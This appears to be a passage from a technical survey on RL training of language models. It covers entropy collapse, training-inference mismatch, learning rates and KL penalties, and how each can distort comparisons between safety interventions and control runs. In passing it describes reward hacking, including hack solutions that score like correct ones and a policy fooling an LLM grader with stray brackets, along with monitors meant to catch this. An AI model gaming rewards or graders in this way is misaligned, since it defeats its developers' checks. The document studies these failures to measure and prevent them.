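All of the remedies prevented the collapse, but none raised average accuracy by even one point over ordinary GRPO, and asymmetric clipping lowered it by one. The last column shows a larger difference. A policy that has collapsed repeats itself, so additional tries add little, while the remedies gained between 2 and 4.5 points. (The researchers scored the best checkpoint of each run, which may hide some late decline.)

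How much an entropy collapse distorts a comparison therefore depends on which capability score is used. Suppose a safety intervention had no effect except to preserve entropy as effectively as these remedies did. In this setting, it would appear to add less than a point to average accuracy but several points to a score that allows many attempts.

Larger models may lose more performance to entropy collapse. KL-Cov, the other method from Cui and colleagues, applies a small penalty to high-covariance tokens. It outperformed GRPO by 2.0 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 points with a 32-billion-parameter model.

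Hao and colleagues found smaller benefits from the same remedies. Averaged over two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain GRPO scored 44.2, asymmetric clipping 44.7, an entropy bonus 44.5, KL-Cov 44.4 and Clip-Cov 45.7. On a 14-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov scored 41.2, below plain GRPO at 42.9. Their own method, STEER, gives less weight to any token whose update would change entropy a lot. It scored highest on both models, with 48.6 on the smaller and 45.2 on the larger. They ran the other methods with settings from the original implementations, so some of this lead may come from tuning.

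In another test, Hao and colleagues removed nearly all clipping. Entropy still collapsed under GRPO, but GRPO's average score was 44.9, no worse than before. This is further evidence that entropy can collapse without causing performance to collapse.

Remedies for entropy collapse can also go too far. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) filters out updates according to how much they change entropy. It counts a run as collapsed when its reward falls by more than half within 50 updates and stays down for at least ten. The run collapsed after about 700 updates when the filter let through more of the updates that raise entropy, and after about 150 when a different filter removed more of the updates that lower it. The direction of the effect was the same with three seeds. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, describes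 a search agent whose entropy collapsed by step 30. In the next two versions, entropy exploded instead, and asymmetric clipping alone did not fix the problem.

One of Yu and colleagues' runs failed even though it used Clip-Cov. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and stayed near zero. Its responses grew until they reached the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every response then failed, so most updates had no differences in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on. In their results table, Yu and colleagues report this run's score from a checkpoint before the failure and label it as such, but the score alone would make the run look healthy.

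### Low entropy in a successful run

Low entropy alone does not show that a control run failed, because entropy also falls as a policy learns the task. In the two-answer example, a policy that is right 99% of the time has the same entropy as one that is right 1% of the time.

Average entropy can fall because the policy succeeds more often, even if entropy stays the same within successful responses and within failed ones. Yu and colleagues found that failed responses had higher entropy per token than successful ones in all 12 of the models they compared. The difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12 when they compared successes and failures on the same questions. Suppose failures average 0.4 nats per token and successes 0.2. Raising the success rate from 30% to 70% would then lower the overall average from 0.34 to 0.26.

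A run can also do well with almost no entropy left. GTPO, one of the objectives Yu and colleagues tested, brought entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The smaller model still solved 61.0% of a set of mathematics problems on its first try, compared with 48.6% before training and 63.8% with GRPO. Given 64 tries, it solved 85.6%, compared with 92.8% before training. Whether this run preserved capability depends on which score matters to the developer.

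*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on long tasks, diagnoses a collapse only when entropy keeps falling and the reward has stopped rising. Training then goes back to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes with an entropy bonus. Even this rule can't fully distinguish a policy that is stuck from one that has learned all it can, since the reward levels off in both cases. To tell which it is, researchers would have to resume training with more entropy and see whether the reward rises again.

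Entropy can also rise in an unstable run. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), a paper on agent training, derives the case where negative covariance makes entropy grow.

### How a safety intervention could keep entropy up

None of these experiments included a safety intervention, but they show that small changes to rewards, samples or prompts can alter entropy. Safety interventions make such changes.

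A penalty can create reward differences in a group that had none. In Wong and colleagues' programming environment, a hack and a correct solution both earn 3.5, so the unmitigated control learns nothing from a group of 15 hacks and one correct solution. With a penalty of 3.0 on each hack, the GRPO formula gives the correct solution an advantage of +3.87 and each hack −0.26. By the covariance rule, entropy should then rise while correct solutions are rare and fall once they are common, but this is still hypothetical for a safety penalty. The change in entropy also wouldn't be entirely accidental, because the penalty is meant to move the model from hacks to real solutions.

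A faulty monitor could restart training in groups where nobody would want it to. Suppose all 16 responses in a group are correct and honest, and the monitor wrongly flags each one independently with a probability of 5%. At least one response would be flagged in 56% of such groups, and these groups would produce an update where the control has none. If the errors are random, the updates cancel out on average and only add noise. If the monitor tends to flag the model's most common way of solving a problem, the updates would push the policy towards other solutions and could raise entropy, though this effect is hypothetical.

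Dropping samples has better experimental support. Jin and colleagues ignored a small, random share of the tokens with positive advantages. Final entropy was 0.058, about three times that of ordinary GRPO, and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries rose from 71.3% to 73.1%. Average accuracy did not change. This shows that dropping tokens can keep entropy higher even when the tokens are chosen at random. A safety method that discards flagged responses could have the same side effect, because a successful hack earns a high reward and usually has a positive advantage. That extension is hypothetical, but a second control run could test it by discarding the same number of high-reward responses at random.

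An intervention that alters prompts might raise entropy by making the training data more varied, for example if it adds differently worded instructions against cheating. This is the most speculative of the possibilities. Jin and colleagues found that less varied data usually led to lower entropy, but they varied the selection of problems, not the wording of instructions. Adding the same sentence to every prompt would add no variety. Removing whole prompts could even lower entropy, since the models trained on the smallest sets in their study ended with the lowest entropy.

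## Divergence from software mismatch and optimizer settings

A run that diverges loses what the model had already learned, whereas a run whose entropy collapses usually just stops improving. Divergence can happen even if the reward, data and algorithm are all sound. The cause may be a small numerical mismatch between the programs that carry out the training, or a learning rate slightly too high for the setup. Either can make a control run diverge while a similar run with a safety intervention stays stable.

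### Two programs, two probabilities

Developers usually use two programs for reinforcement learning. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the responses quickly, and a training program computes the updates. Both load the same weights, but they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens because they add numbers in different orders and computers round the result of each addition. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Most training uses 16 bits, which makes the errors much smaller, but a language model performs billions of additions for every token.

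This training-inference mismatch breaks an assumption of the update rule, which treats the responses as samples from the current policy. They actually come from the inference engine's slightly different version of it. For a token $y$ that follows the text $h$, the ratio

$$k = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y\mid h)}$$

measures the disagreement, and equals 1 when the programs agree. The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios of its tokens.

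If the training program puts every token's probability 1% too high, the ratio over 500 tokens grows to $1.01^{500} \approx 145$, meaning the response is 145 times as likely under the training program as under the engine that generated it. If every probability is 1% too low, the ratio shrinks to $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$, or about 1/152. When the 1% errors go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and 500 of them typically multiply to a factor of only about 1.25 either way.

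The errors also vary from word to word. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example of a sentence generated by Qwen3-8B, in which the two programs agree almost exactly on most words. After "The problem states", however, the inference engine assigned the highest probability to "that", while the training program assigned 56% to a colon and a line break.

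The ratio $\rho$ in the GRPO objective is supposed to measure how far the policy has moved since it wrote the response. With two programs, the full ratio has two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{infer}}^{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}^{\text{old}}}{\pi_{\text{infer}}^{\text{old}}}$$

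The first factor is the policy's movement and the second is the mismatch $k$. Clipping only the first factor leaves the mismatch unchanged.

### An experiment with no mismatch

Bad settings, flawed rewards and reward hacking can all make a run collapse, so a collapse that coincides with mismatch doesn't prove that mismatch caused it. To test the cause, the zero-mismatch study introduced VeXact, an inference engine that uses the training program's own model code and always adds numbers in the same order. Training and inference then compute bit-for-bit identical probabilities. The study trained the same models with VeXact and with vLLM and changed nothing else.

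The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch and has no clipping to hide the effects of mismatch. With vLLM, the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until about step 280 and then got worse. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation reward on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact and the same algorithm, data and settings, the model kept improving and finished with a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. A 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact.

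GRPO uses the probability each token had when the model generated it. The training program either recomputes this probability or takes it from the inference engine. In tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, where the two values are identical. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it dropped from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and was close to zero after step 1,665. With vLLM's own probabilities, it fell to about 0.4. Experiments with two more seeds, a second dataset and a Llama model led to the same conclusion.

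The VeXact study explains each failure differently. Recomputed probabilities describe a policy that didn't generate the responses, and the resulting error distorts the updates differently for good and bad responses. Using the engine's own probabilities avoids this problem, but the optimizer still improves the training program's version of the policy, and the improvement may not carry over to the engine. In the first ten steps of a test on school mathematics, 17.3% of tokens became more likely despite a negative advantage or less likely despite a positive one, compared with none under VeXact. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) similarly argues that the performance of the inference engine's version is what matters, because developers deploy that version.

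These failures can be hard to detect early. In the run with recomputed probabilities, the usual estimates of how far each update moved the policy stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was falling. A researcher who watched only those estimates would have thought the control was stable.

### Is mismatch the cause or a symptom?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that mismatch is an optimization problem as well as a rounding problem. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed at around step 300. At the same time, the disagreement between the two programs rose sharply, as did the gradient norm (the overall size of the update signal). When they lowered the learning rate from one millionth to one ten-millionth, the disagreement stayed small. The learning rate shouldn't affect the disagreement if it were only background noise. They suspect that large updates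 push the weights into regions where the same rounding errors have bigger effects, but they leave the question open.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, look for the source of the mismatch inside the model. They compare an ordinary ("dense") model with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. The raw scores (logits) that the training and inference programs computed for each possible next token differed by more than 0.5 in 0.003% of cases for the dense model and 9.87% for the mixture of experts. In the dense model, the pattern looked like ordinary rounding error. In the mixture of experts, a tiny rounding difference could send a token to a different expert, and the two programs chose the same experts in all 24 layers at only 8% of positions. Even at those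 positions, 4.5% of the scores differed by more than 0.5, so routing does not fully explain the mismatch.

So the VeXact study treats mismatch as a cause of collapse in its own right, Zhang and colleagues treat it as a failure that grows with the optimization, and Yu, Zhao and colleagues trace it to rounding and routing and try to limit its effect on the updates. Marek and Ryabinin's analysis helps to connect these views, because it shows how even a constant error could grow into a collapse. At any point in a response, let $s$ be the change in weights that makes the sampled token more likely, and $R$ the reward or advantage of the response. If the inference engine samples from $q$, the average update is

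$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \mathrm{Cov}_q(R,s)$$

The covariance term contains the useful information about which tokens led to reward. The other term, called drift, should be zero because probabilities sum to one, so the average push on them cancels out. With mismatch, it doesn't cancel, and where the expected advantage is positive, drift pulls the trained policy towards the engine's distorted copy of that policy. The engine then loads the new weights and distorts them in the same way, so the error builds up.

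Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two factors of the full ratio separately. In 40-step runs with an 8-bit inference engine, the numerical error stayed at about 0.02 nats per token, or 2%. When the engine kept its original weights, the gap caused by the policy's movement grew about 100-fold.

The constant numerical error seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' findings, but their runs lasted much longer and allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens. They also define their measure as a sum of the differences over a whole response, so it can rise just because responses get longer. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that the largest disagreement in a batch grew during training in most of their corrected runs, so the typical error may stay constant while the extreme ones get worse.

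The VeXact experiment is the best evidence on causation because removing the mismatch prevented the collapse. But Zhang and colleagues prevented a collapse by lowering the learning rate and leaving the mismatch in place. The two results are compatible if a collapse requires both mismatch and updates large enough to amplify it. Zhang and colleagues also saw a collapse with a more precise number format, but that format reduces mismatch without eliminating it, so this doesn't refute the VeXact result. Repeating their high-learning-rate runs with VeXact would be a direct test.

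### Learning rate, schedule and stale samples

Zhang and colleagues argue that a lower learning rate helps because, for small steps, the expected progress from an update is proportional to the learning rate, while the expected damage from noise is proportional to its square. Reducing the learning rate tenfold therefore reduces the expected progress per update tenfold and the expected noise damage a hundredfold.

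A low learning rate throughout training would waste the early phase, when training is still stable, so they propose a schedule based on a warning sign, a sudden jump in average response length. Length tripled in both of their models, at about step 110 in the 4-billion-parameter model and step 90 in an 8-billion-parameter one. The schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value, and each interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps before the jump. This stabilized both models. On the smaller one, an interval of 204 steps prevented collapse, while one of 250 only delayed it. The factor of 1.8 comes from only these two models, so it may not hold elsewhere.

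A related danger is stale samples, which are responses generated by an older copy of the policy. Many systems keep generating text while the training program updates the weights, and only occasionally send the new weights to the inference engine. Song and colleagues varied both the learning rate and the number of updates between weight transfers. The table shows how many updates two small Llama models completed before collapsing.

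| Learning rate | New weights every 8 updates | Every 16 updates | Every 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the learning rate multiplied by the interval. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. *When* it collapsed depended only on the learning rate, and halving the rate doubled the time. (Most of these runs used a single seed, and the researchers could date a collapse only to the nearest transfer of weights.)

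The limit also differs between models. Qwen3-8B lasted twice as long as the Llama models at each rate that made it collapse. With a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and new weights every 16 updates, an experiment that stopped after 200 updates would have shown a collapsed Llama and an apparently healthy Qwen.

Warmup raises the learning rate gradually at the start of a run. There is little evidence that it helps in reinforcement learning. The schedule that prevented the collapse in Gan and colleagues' web-page experiments combined warmup with a later decay, so the result doesn't show which part helped. A clearer example comes from pretraining, where a model learns to predict ordinary text. In one sweep in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), shortening the warmup from 2,000 to 1,000 steps left the loss at 7.73 instead of 3.54. Pretraining usually uses much higher learning rates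 than reinforcement learning (0.008 in this sweep), so the result may not carry over.

### Adam, gradient clipping and batch size

The AdamW optimizer and its predecessor, Adam, keep two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square, and use both to set the size of the step:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g,\qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2,\qquad \text{step} = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

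Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The full algorithm also corrects the averages early in training. With β1 = 0.9, the first average covers roughly the last ten updates, and with β2 = 0.999, the second covers roughly the last thousand. The small constant ε keeps the step from becoming too large when $v$ is close to zero.

If all gradients become ten times larger, the numerator and denominator both eventually grow tenfold, and the step returns to about its usual size. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and suddenly jumps to 10. After ten updates, $m$ has risen to 6.9 but $\sqrt{v}$ only to 1.4, so the step is almost five times its usual size. With β2 = 0.95, $\sqrt{v}$ would be 6.4 and the step only 8% larger than usual. A lower β2 thus protects against sudden changes, although it also makes the denominator noisier.

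The preceding argument is arithmetic, and direct evidence from reinforcement learning is scarce. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) notes that reinforcement learning tends to use a larger ε than supervised learning, and illustrates, though not with language models, how a large ε can stabilize training by avoiding division by small values. In the pretraining sweep, the loss stayed between 3.542 and 3.548 for every ε tried from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰. Song and colleagues used AdamW and think its rescaling helps explain why collapse times follow the learning rate so closely, but they varied the learning rate and not Adam's own settings. Marek and Ryabinin and Li and colleagues used plain gradient descent (SGD) and their runs still collapsed, so Adam can't be the only cause. How much β1, β2 and ε matter for GRPO remains unclear.

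Gradient clipping shrinks any update whose gradient norm exceeds a threshold, which limits the damage from a single bad batch. Clipping isn't enough by itself, since Zhang and colleagues clipped at a norm of 1 and their runs still collapsed. They don't report runs without it, so it may have delayed the collapse. The VeXact study suggests a reason for its limits. In the GRPO run with recomputed probabilities, the reward started falling long before the gradient norm spiked. Clipping acts only on the spike, so it doesn't correct a bias that pushes every ordinary-sized update in the same direction.

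Larger batches have a similar limitation. Averaging over twice as many independent responses halves the variance of the update, which reduces the damage from noise. It doesn't reduce drift, which is the same on average in a batch of any size. This is also theory, since Zhang and colleagues used a batch of 64 prompts throughout and Marek and Ryabinin focused on the size and source of the mismatch.

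### Numerical precision and ratio corrections

The two common 16-bit formats are BF16 and FP16. FP16 uses more bits for precision and fewer for range, so it rounds less coarsely. Earlier researchers reported that switching from BF16 to FP16 makes training more stable. Later results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues saw much the same collapse in both formats. Yu, Zhao and colleagues tested three mixture-of-experts models and found that FP16 raised average accuracy by at most 0.3 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

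Much coarser formats, which developers use in the inference engine to save time and memory, do make a clear difference. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model with an 8-bit engine and no correction, and it reached 58% training accuracy. When they also reduced the engine's cache of earlier tokens to a 4-bit format, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps.

Researchers can also leave the mismatch in place and correct for it. Importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio $k$. This is right on average, but a few tokens with huge ratios can dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling therefore caps the ratio, often at 2. Masked versions ignore tokens or whole responses whose ratio is too extreme. Marek and Ryabinin's score centering instead subtracts the drift term. With the most severe quantization of the 30-billion-parameter model, score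 centering reached 30% accuracy, compared with 12% for truncated importance sampling and under 5% for every other method.

The correction that works depends on the source of the mismatch. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on the Countdown number puzzle, once with an 8-bit engine and once with an engine that kept its original weights. The model solved 8.2% of the test problems before training and 46.5% after training with an up-to-date engine at normal precision.

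| Correction | 8-bit engine | Stale engine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

In contrast, Marek and Ryabinin report that their PPO runs with clipping did not collapse when trained on stale samples. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of reference policy. Their PPO runs compare the new policy with the policy just before each batch, so clipping does not account for the staleness. It would if the comparison used the stale weights that generated the responses. Two setups can therefore both be described as "PPO with clipping" and differ greatly in stability.

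Yu, Zhao and colleagues observe that the same disagreement changes the ratio a lot for an unlikely token but hardly at all for a near-certain one. Their method, calibrated importance sampling, therefore caps the ratio at $1 + 2.3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the training program gives the token. The cap is 3.07 for a token with a probability of 10% and 1.02 for one with 99%.

On the smallest of the three models, accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks averaged 31.0% without correction, 31.4% with the ratio capped at 2, and 34.8% with the new method. A masking method called IcePop reached 34.2%. The value of 2.3 was the best of the eight tried on these same benchmarks, which may account for some of the new method's lead. The uncorrected runs didn't collapse in their 87 updates, but they learned less, and the final score wouldn't show why. If a researcher used the new method in the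 intervention run but not in the control, the intervention would seem to raise accuracy by almost 4 points.

A badly chosen correction can be worse than none. When Yu, Zhao and colleagues lowered the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13, average accuracy fell to 8.9%, below the untrained model's 28.9%.

### Why identical settings can be unfair

Using the same settings for both runs prevents a researcher from tuning one more than the other, but the comparison can still be unfair because an intervention changes the rewards, responses or batches, which help determine which settings are stable. The same learning rate can be safe in one run and too high in the other. No experiment described so far shows a safety intervention moving a run across a stability limit, so the examples below are inferences from the results above.

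Reward scale is the simplest case. With plain gradient descent, and advantages that subtract the group mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Li and colleagues, who used this kind of update, found that the course of training depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so doubling the reward scale should produce in 20 steps roughly what would otherwise take 40. With a stale engine and score centering, that would raise divergence from 4 to 32 times the normal variation between runs. GRPO and Adam both cancel a constant change of scale, so ordinary GRPO runs largely avoid this problem.

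They are less protected against changes during a run. If a monitor starts catching a new kind of hack at step 500, gradients may suddenly grow, and Adam takes time to adjust. In the earlier calculation, a tenfold jump made the steps almost five times too large for a while. A control without the monitor wouldn't have this jump, so in this case the comparison would be biased against the intervention.

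Changing the average reward can also affect stability. Marek and Ryabinin trained a model with slightly distorted weights in the inference engine and compared several ways of assigning rewards. Training was least stable when correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0, and most stable when they subtracted the group mean. This fits their theory, in which drift is proportional to the expected reward. If an intervention adds a bonus for safe behaviour after the group mean is subtracted, it could raise the average advantage and therefore the drift.

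Differences in response length may be the most likely way for software mismatch to inflate an intervention's apparent benefit. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error from mismatch is at most proportional to the square of the response length. Suppose the control's responses grow from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, while a safety penalty happens to keep the intervention's responses at 1,000. The upper bound on the error is then nine times higher in the control, though the actual error may grow more slowly. If this error makes the control collapse, the intervention appears to preserve capability when it has only kept the responses short. An intervention that asks the model to explain its reasoning could have the opposite effect by lengthening responses.

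Methods that discard flagged responses reduce the effective batch size. If a monitor removes half of the responses, the variance of the update doubles, and the learning rate would have to fall by about 30% to keep the damage from noise the same, according to Zhang and colleagues' formula. One of the masking methods that Yu, Zhao and colleagues tested removed 95% of all responses, and average accuracy was no better than without correction. Li and colleagues add that selecting responses by their reward is a form of mismatch, because the remaining batch is no longer a fair sample of the policy's output.

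Even the time a monitor takes could affect whether training is stable. Suppose a Llama model trains with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and its inference engine gets new weights every 8 updates, a combination that was stable in Song and colleagues' experiments. If a slow monitor delays the responses so that the engine gets new weights only every 16 updates, the intervention run now uses a combination that collapsed after 160 updates in those experiments. The researcher would have changed none of the listed settings, and might conclude that the safety method had destroyed the model's abilities.

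## KL penalties as a stabilizer and as a confounder

A KL penalty can keep a run from collapsing, but it also changes what the policy learns, including the behaviour a safety study is meant to measure. Using the penalty in only one of the two runs therefore confounds the comparison, and using it in both can hide that behaviour.

### What the penalty does to the best policy

Training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

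$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward of response $y$. To find the best policy, take the derivative with respect to each probability $\pi(y)$, add a constant $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero:

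$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation and describes the solution as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward.

Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the KL coefficient β is 0.5. The best policy gives correct answers a weight of 0.2 × e² = 1.48 and wrong ones a weight of 0.8, so it is right 1.48/2.28, or about 65%, of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.47 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.24 and a net score of 0.41. A policy that was always right would get a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.805, for a net score of 0.195, slightly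 below the reference model's 0.2.

The limit disappears quickly as β falls. At β = 0.1, the best policy is right 99.98% of the time, and at β = 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, it is wrong about once in 18 billion tries.

GRPO loosens the limit further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. At a 20% success rate the standard deviation is 0.4, so the reward gap between right and wrong answers grows from 1 to 2.5, and with β = 0.5 the target success rate of the first update is 97% instead of 65%. The same β can therefore set quite different limits under two update rules. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that GRPO's success rate under 0/1 rewards converges to a fixed point that always exceeds the reference model's success rate and depends on both that rate and β.

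### Why a tiny β can still matter

The formula describes the policy that training would reach if nothing went wrong, but a small penalty can still affect the course of training. When every answer in a GRPO group gets the same reward, the rewards contribute no gradient, but a KL term in the loss still pulls the policy towards the reference model, which usually gives more varied answers.

In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent the collapse. The researchers suspect that this depends on their task. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, gives a clearer example of a penalty affecting the course of training. Without a penalty, the entropy of a Gemma model fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps, and accuracy soon levelled off. A second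 run started with β = 0.005, lowered it to 0.001 at step 40 and removed it at step 80. Its accuracy kept improving well past the point where the first run stalled, although by then both runs had the same objective.

Some researchers add the penalty to make a control stronger. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compares a new method with GRPO on tasks that give a reward only at the end. Plain GRPO collapsed there, with errors rising during training, so the researchers gave the control a penalty of β = 0.04. This made the new method harder to beat. (Their penalty measures the distance from the policy that wrote the responses, not from a fixed reference model, so the figure isn't comparable with the 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*.)

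A larger penalty doesn't always solve the problem. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), β = 0.04 delayed GRPO's collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. *ARMOR* (2026) suggests that the penalty may fail to preserve variety because it penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but doesn't directly penalize the policy for dropping responses that the reference model would give. Suppose the reference model has five equally likely ways of solving a problem and the policy keeps only one. The KL divergence is log 5, or 1.61 nats. At β = 0.001, this reduces the reward by 0.0016, so even a tiny gain in reward from the favoured solution would outweigh the penalty.

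### Estimators, and where the penalty goes

No program can sum over every possible response, so software estimates the KL divergence from the sampled ones. With $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, the common estimators are

$$K_1=-\log q,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log q)^2,\qquad K_3=q-1-\log q$$

The KL estimators K1 and K3 are both correct on average, and K3 usually varies less. The training software can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that software that subtracts it from the reward usually spreads the penalty over the tokens, while the main reward arrives at the end of the response.

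*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that a KL estimate that is correct on average can still produce the wrong update. Changing the weights changes both the estimate for a given response and how often the policy produces that response. Putting the estimate in the loss captures only the first effect, and putting it in the reward captures only the second.

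In this example, a policy gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2, while the reference model gives each with 0.5. The table shows the average pull on the gap between the two logits, with positive numbers meaning a pull back towards the reference model. The last column reports results from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using fresh samples.

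| Estimator | Placement | Pull in the example | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | 0.22 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | −0.08 | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | 0.30 | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no pull on average and only adds noise. K3 in the reward pushes the wrong way in this example. It is 0.58 for the rare answer and 0.10 for the common one, so subtracting it from the reward penalizes the answer that the policy already gives too rarely. Shah and colleagues saw complete or partial collapse with K3 in the reward at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1. A control run can therefore collapse *because* it has a KL penalty, and readers can't tell why if the methods section gives only β.

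GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss. This was stable, but putting K1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model's scores with K1 in the reward were 6% higher in relative terms than with K3 in the loss on mathematics, and 19% higher on science questions outside its training. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. Lower β gave higher scores with both versions.

The choice matters less when the policy stays close to its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with β = 0.001 and found little difference between K3 in the loss and a correct gradient. The difference was large when they trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model whose policy was far from its own at the start. K2 is a biased estimate but gives the correct gradient in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level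 Perspective* (2025) found that K2 was stable on diffusion models, which don't write text from left to right, while K1 and K3 were not, so the stability of K3 in the loss doesn't carry over to every kind of model.

The penalty can also stabilize training on stale samples. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Countdown puzzle at three levels of staleness. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable at β = 0.005 with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) tries to build the correction for stale samples into the penalty itself by penalizing each token for its own divergence and that of all later tokens. It reports higher accuracy than GRPO in all seven matched comparisons.

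### Resetting the reference model

As a policy moves away from a fixed reference model, the KL penalty grows and can dominate the loss, which limits further learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) deals with this by periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimizer.

Each reset loosens the limit. In the worked case, the first stage ends at 65%. If that policy becomes the new reference, the same β = 0.5 gives a best success rate of 93%, the same as β = 0.25 would have given without a reset. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that in general $k$ stages with a penalty of β have the same optimum as one stage with β/$k$.

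In practice the two were not equivalent. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using one reward model for training and a stronger one to judge true quality. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for GRPO with a tuned, fixed penalty. The reward during training was about the same for both, so the difference lay in how well that reward matched true quality. Lowering β over time helped, but less than resets did. On the larger of two Qwen models, however, resets did no better than the fixed penalty (82.0% versus 82.5%).

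### Gradient regularization as an alternative

Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets work because long training between them moves the policy to flatter regions of the reward. Reward hacking, they argue, often exploits sharp peaks, where a small change in a response makes a large difference to its reward. Gradient regularization targets flat regions directly by penalizing the squared gradient norm. The software computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny step along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to correct the update.

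The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A program checked the answers in one version, and a small language model judged them in the other. The policy could fool the language model with stray brackets and tags. The figures for the 0.5-billion-parameter model are averages of three seeds, and those for the 1.5-billion-parameter model come from single runs.

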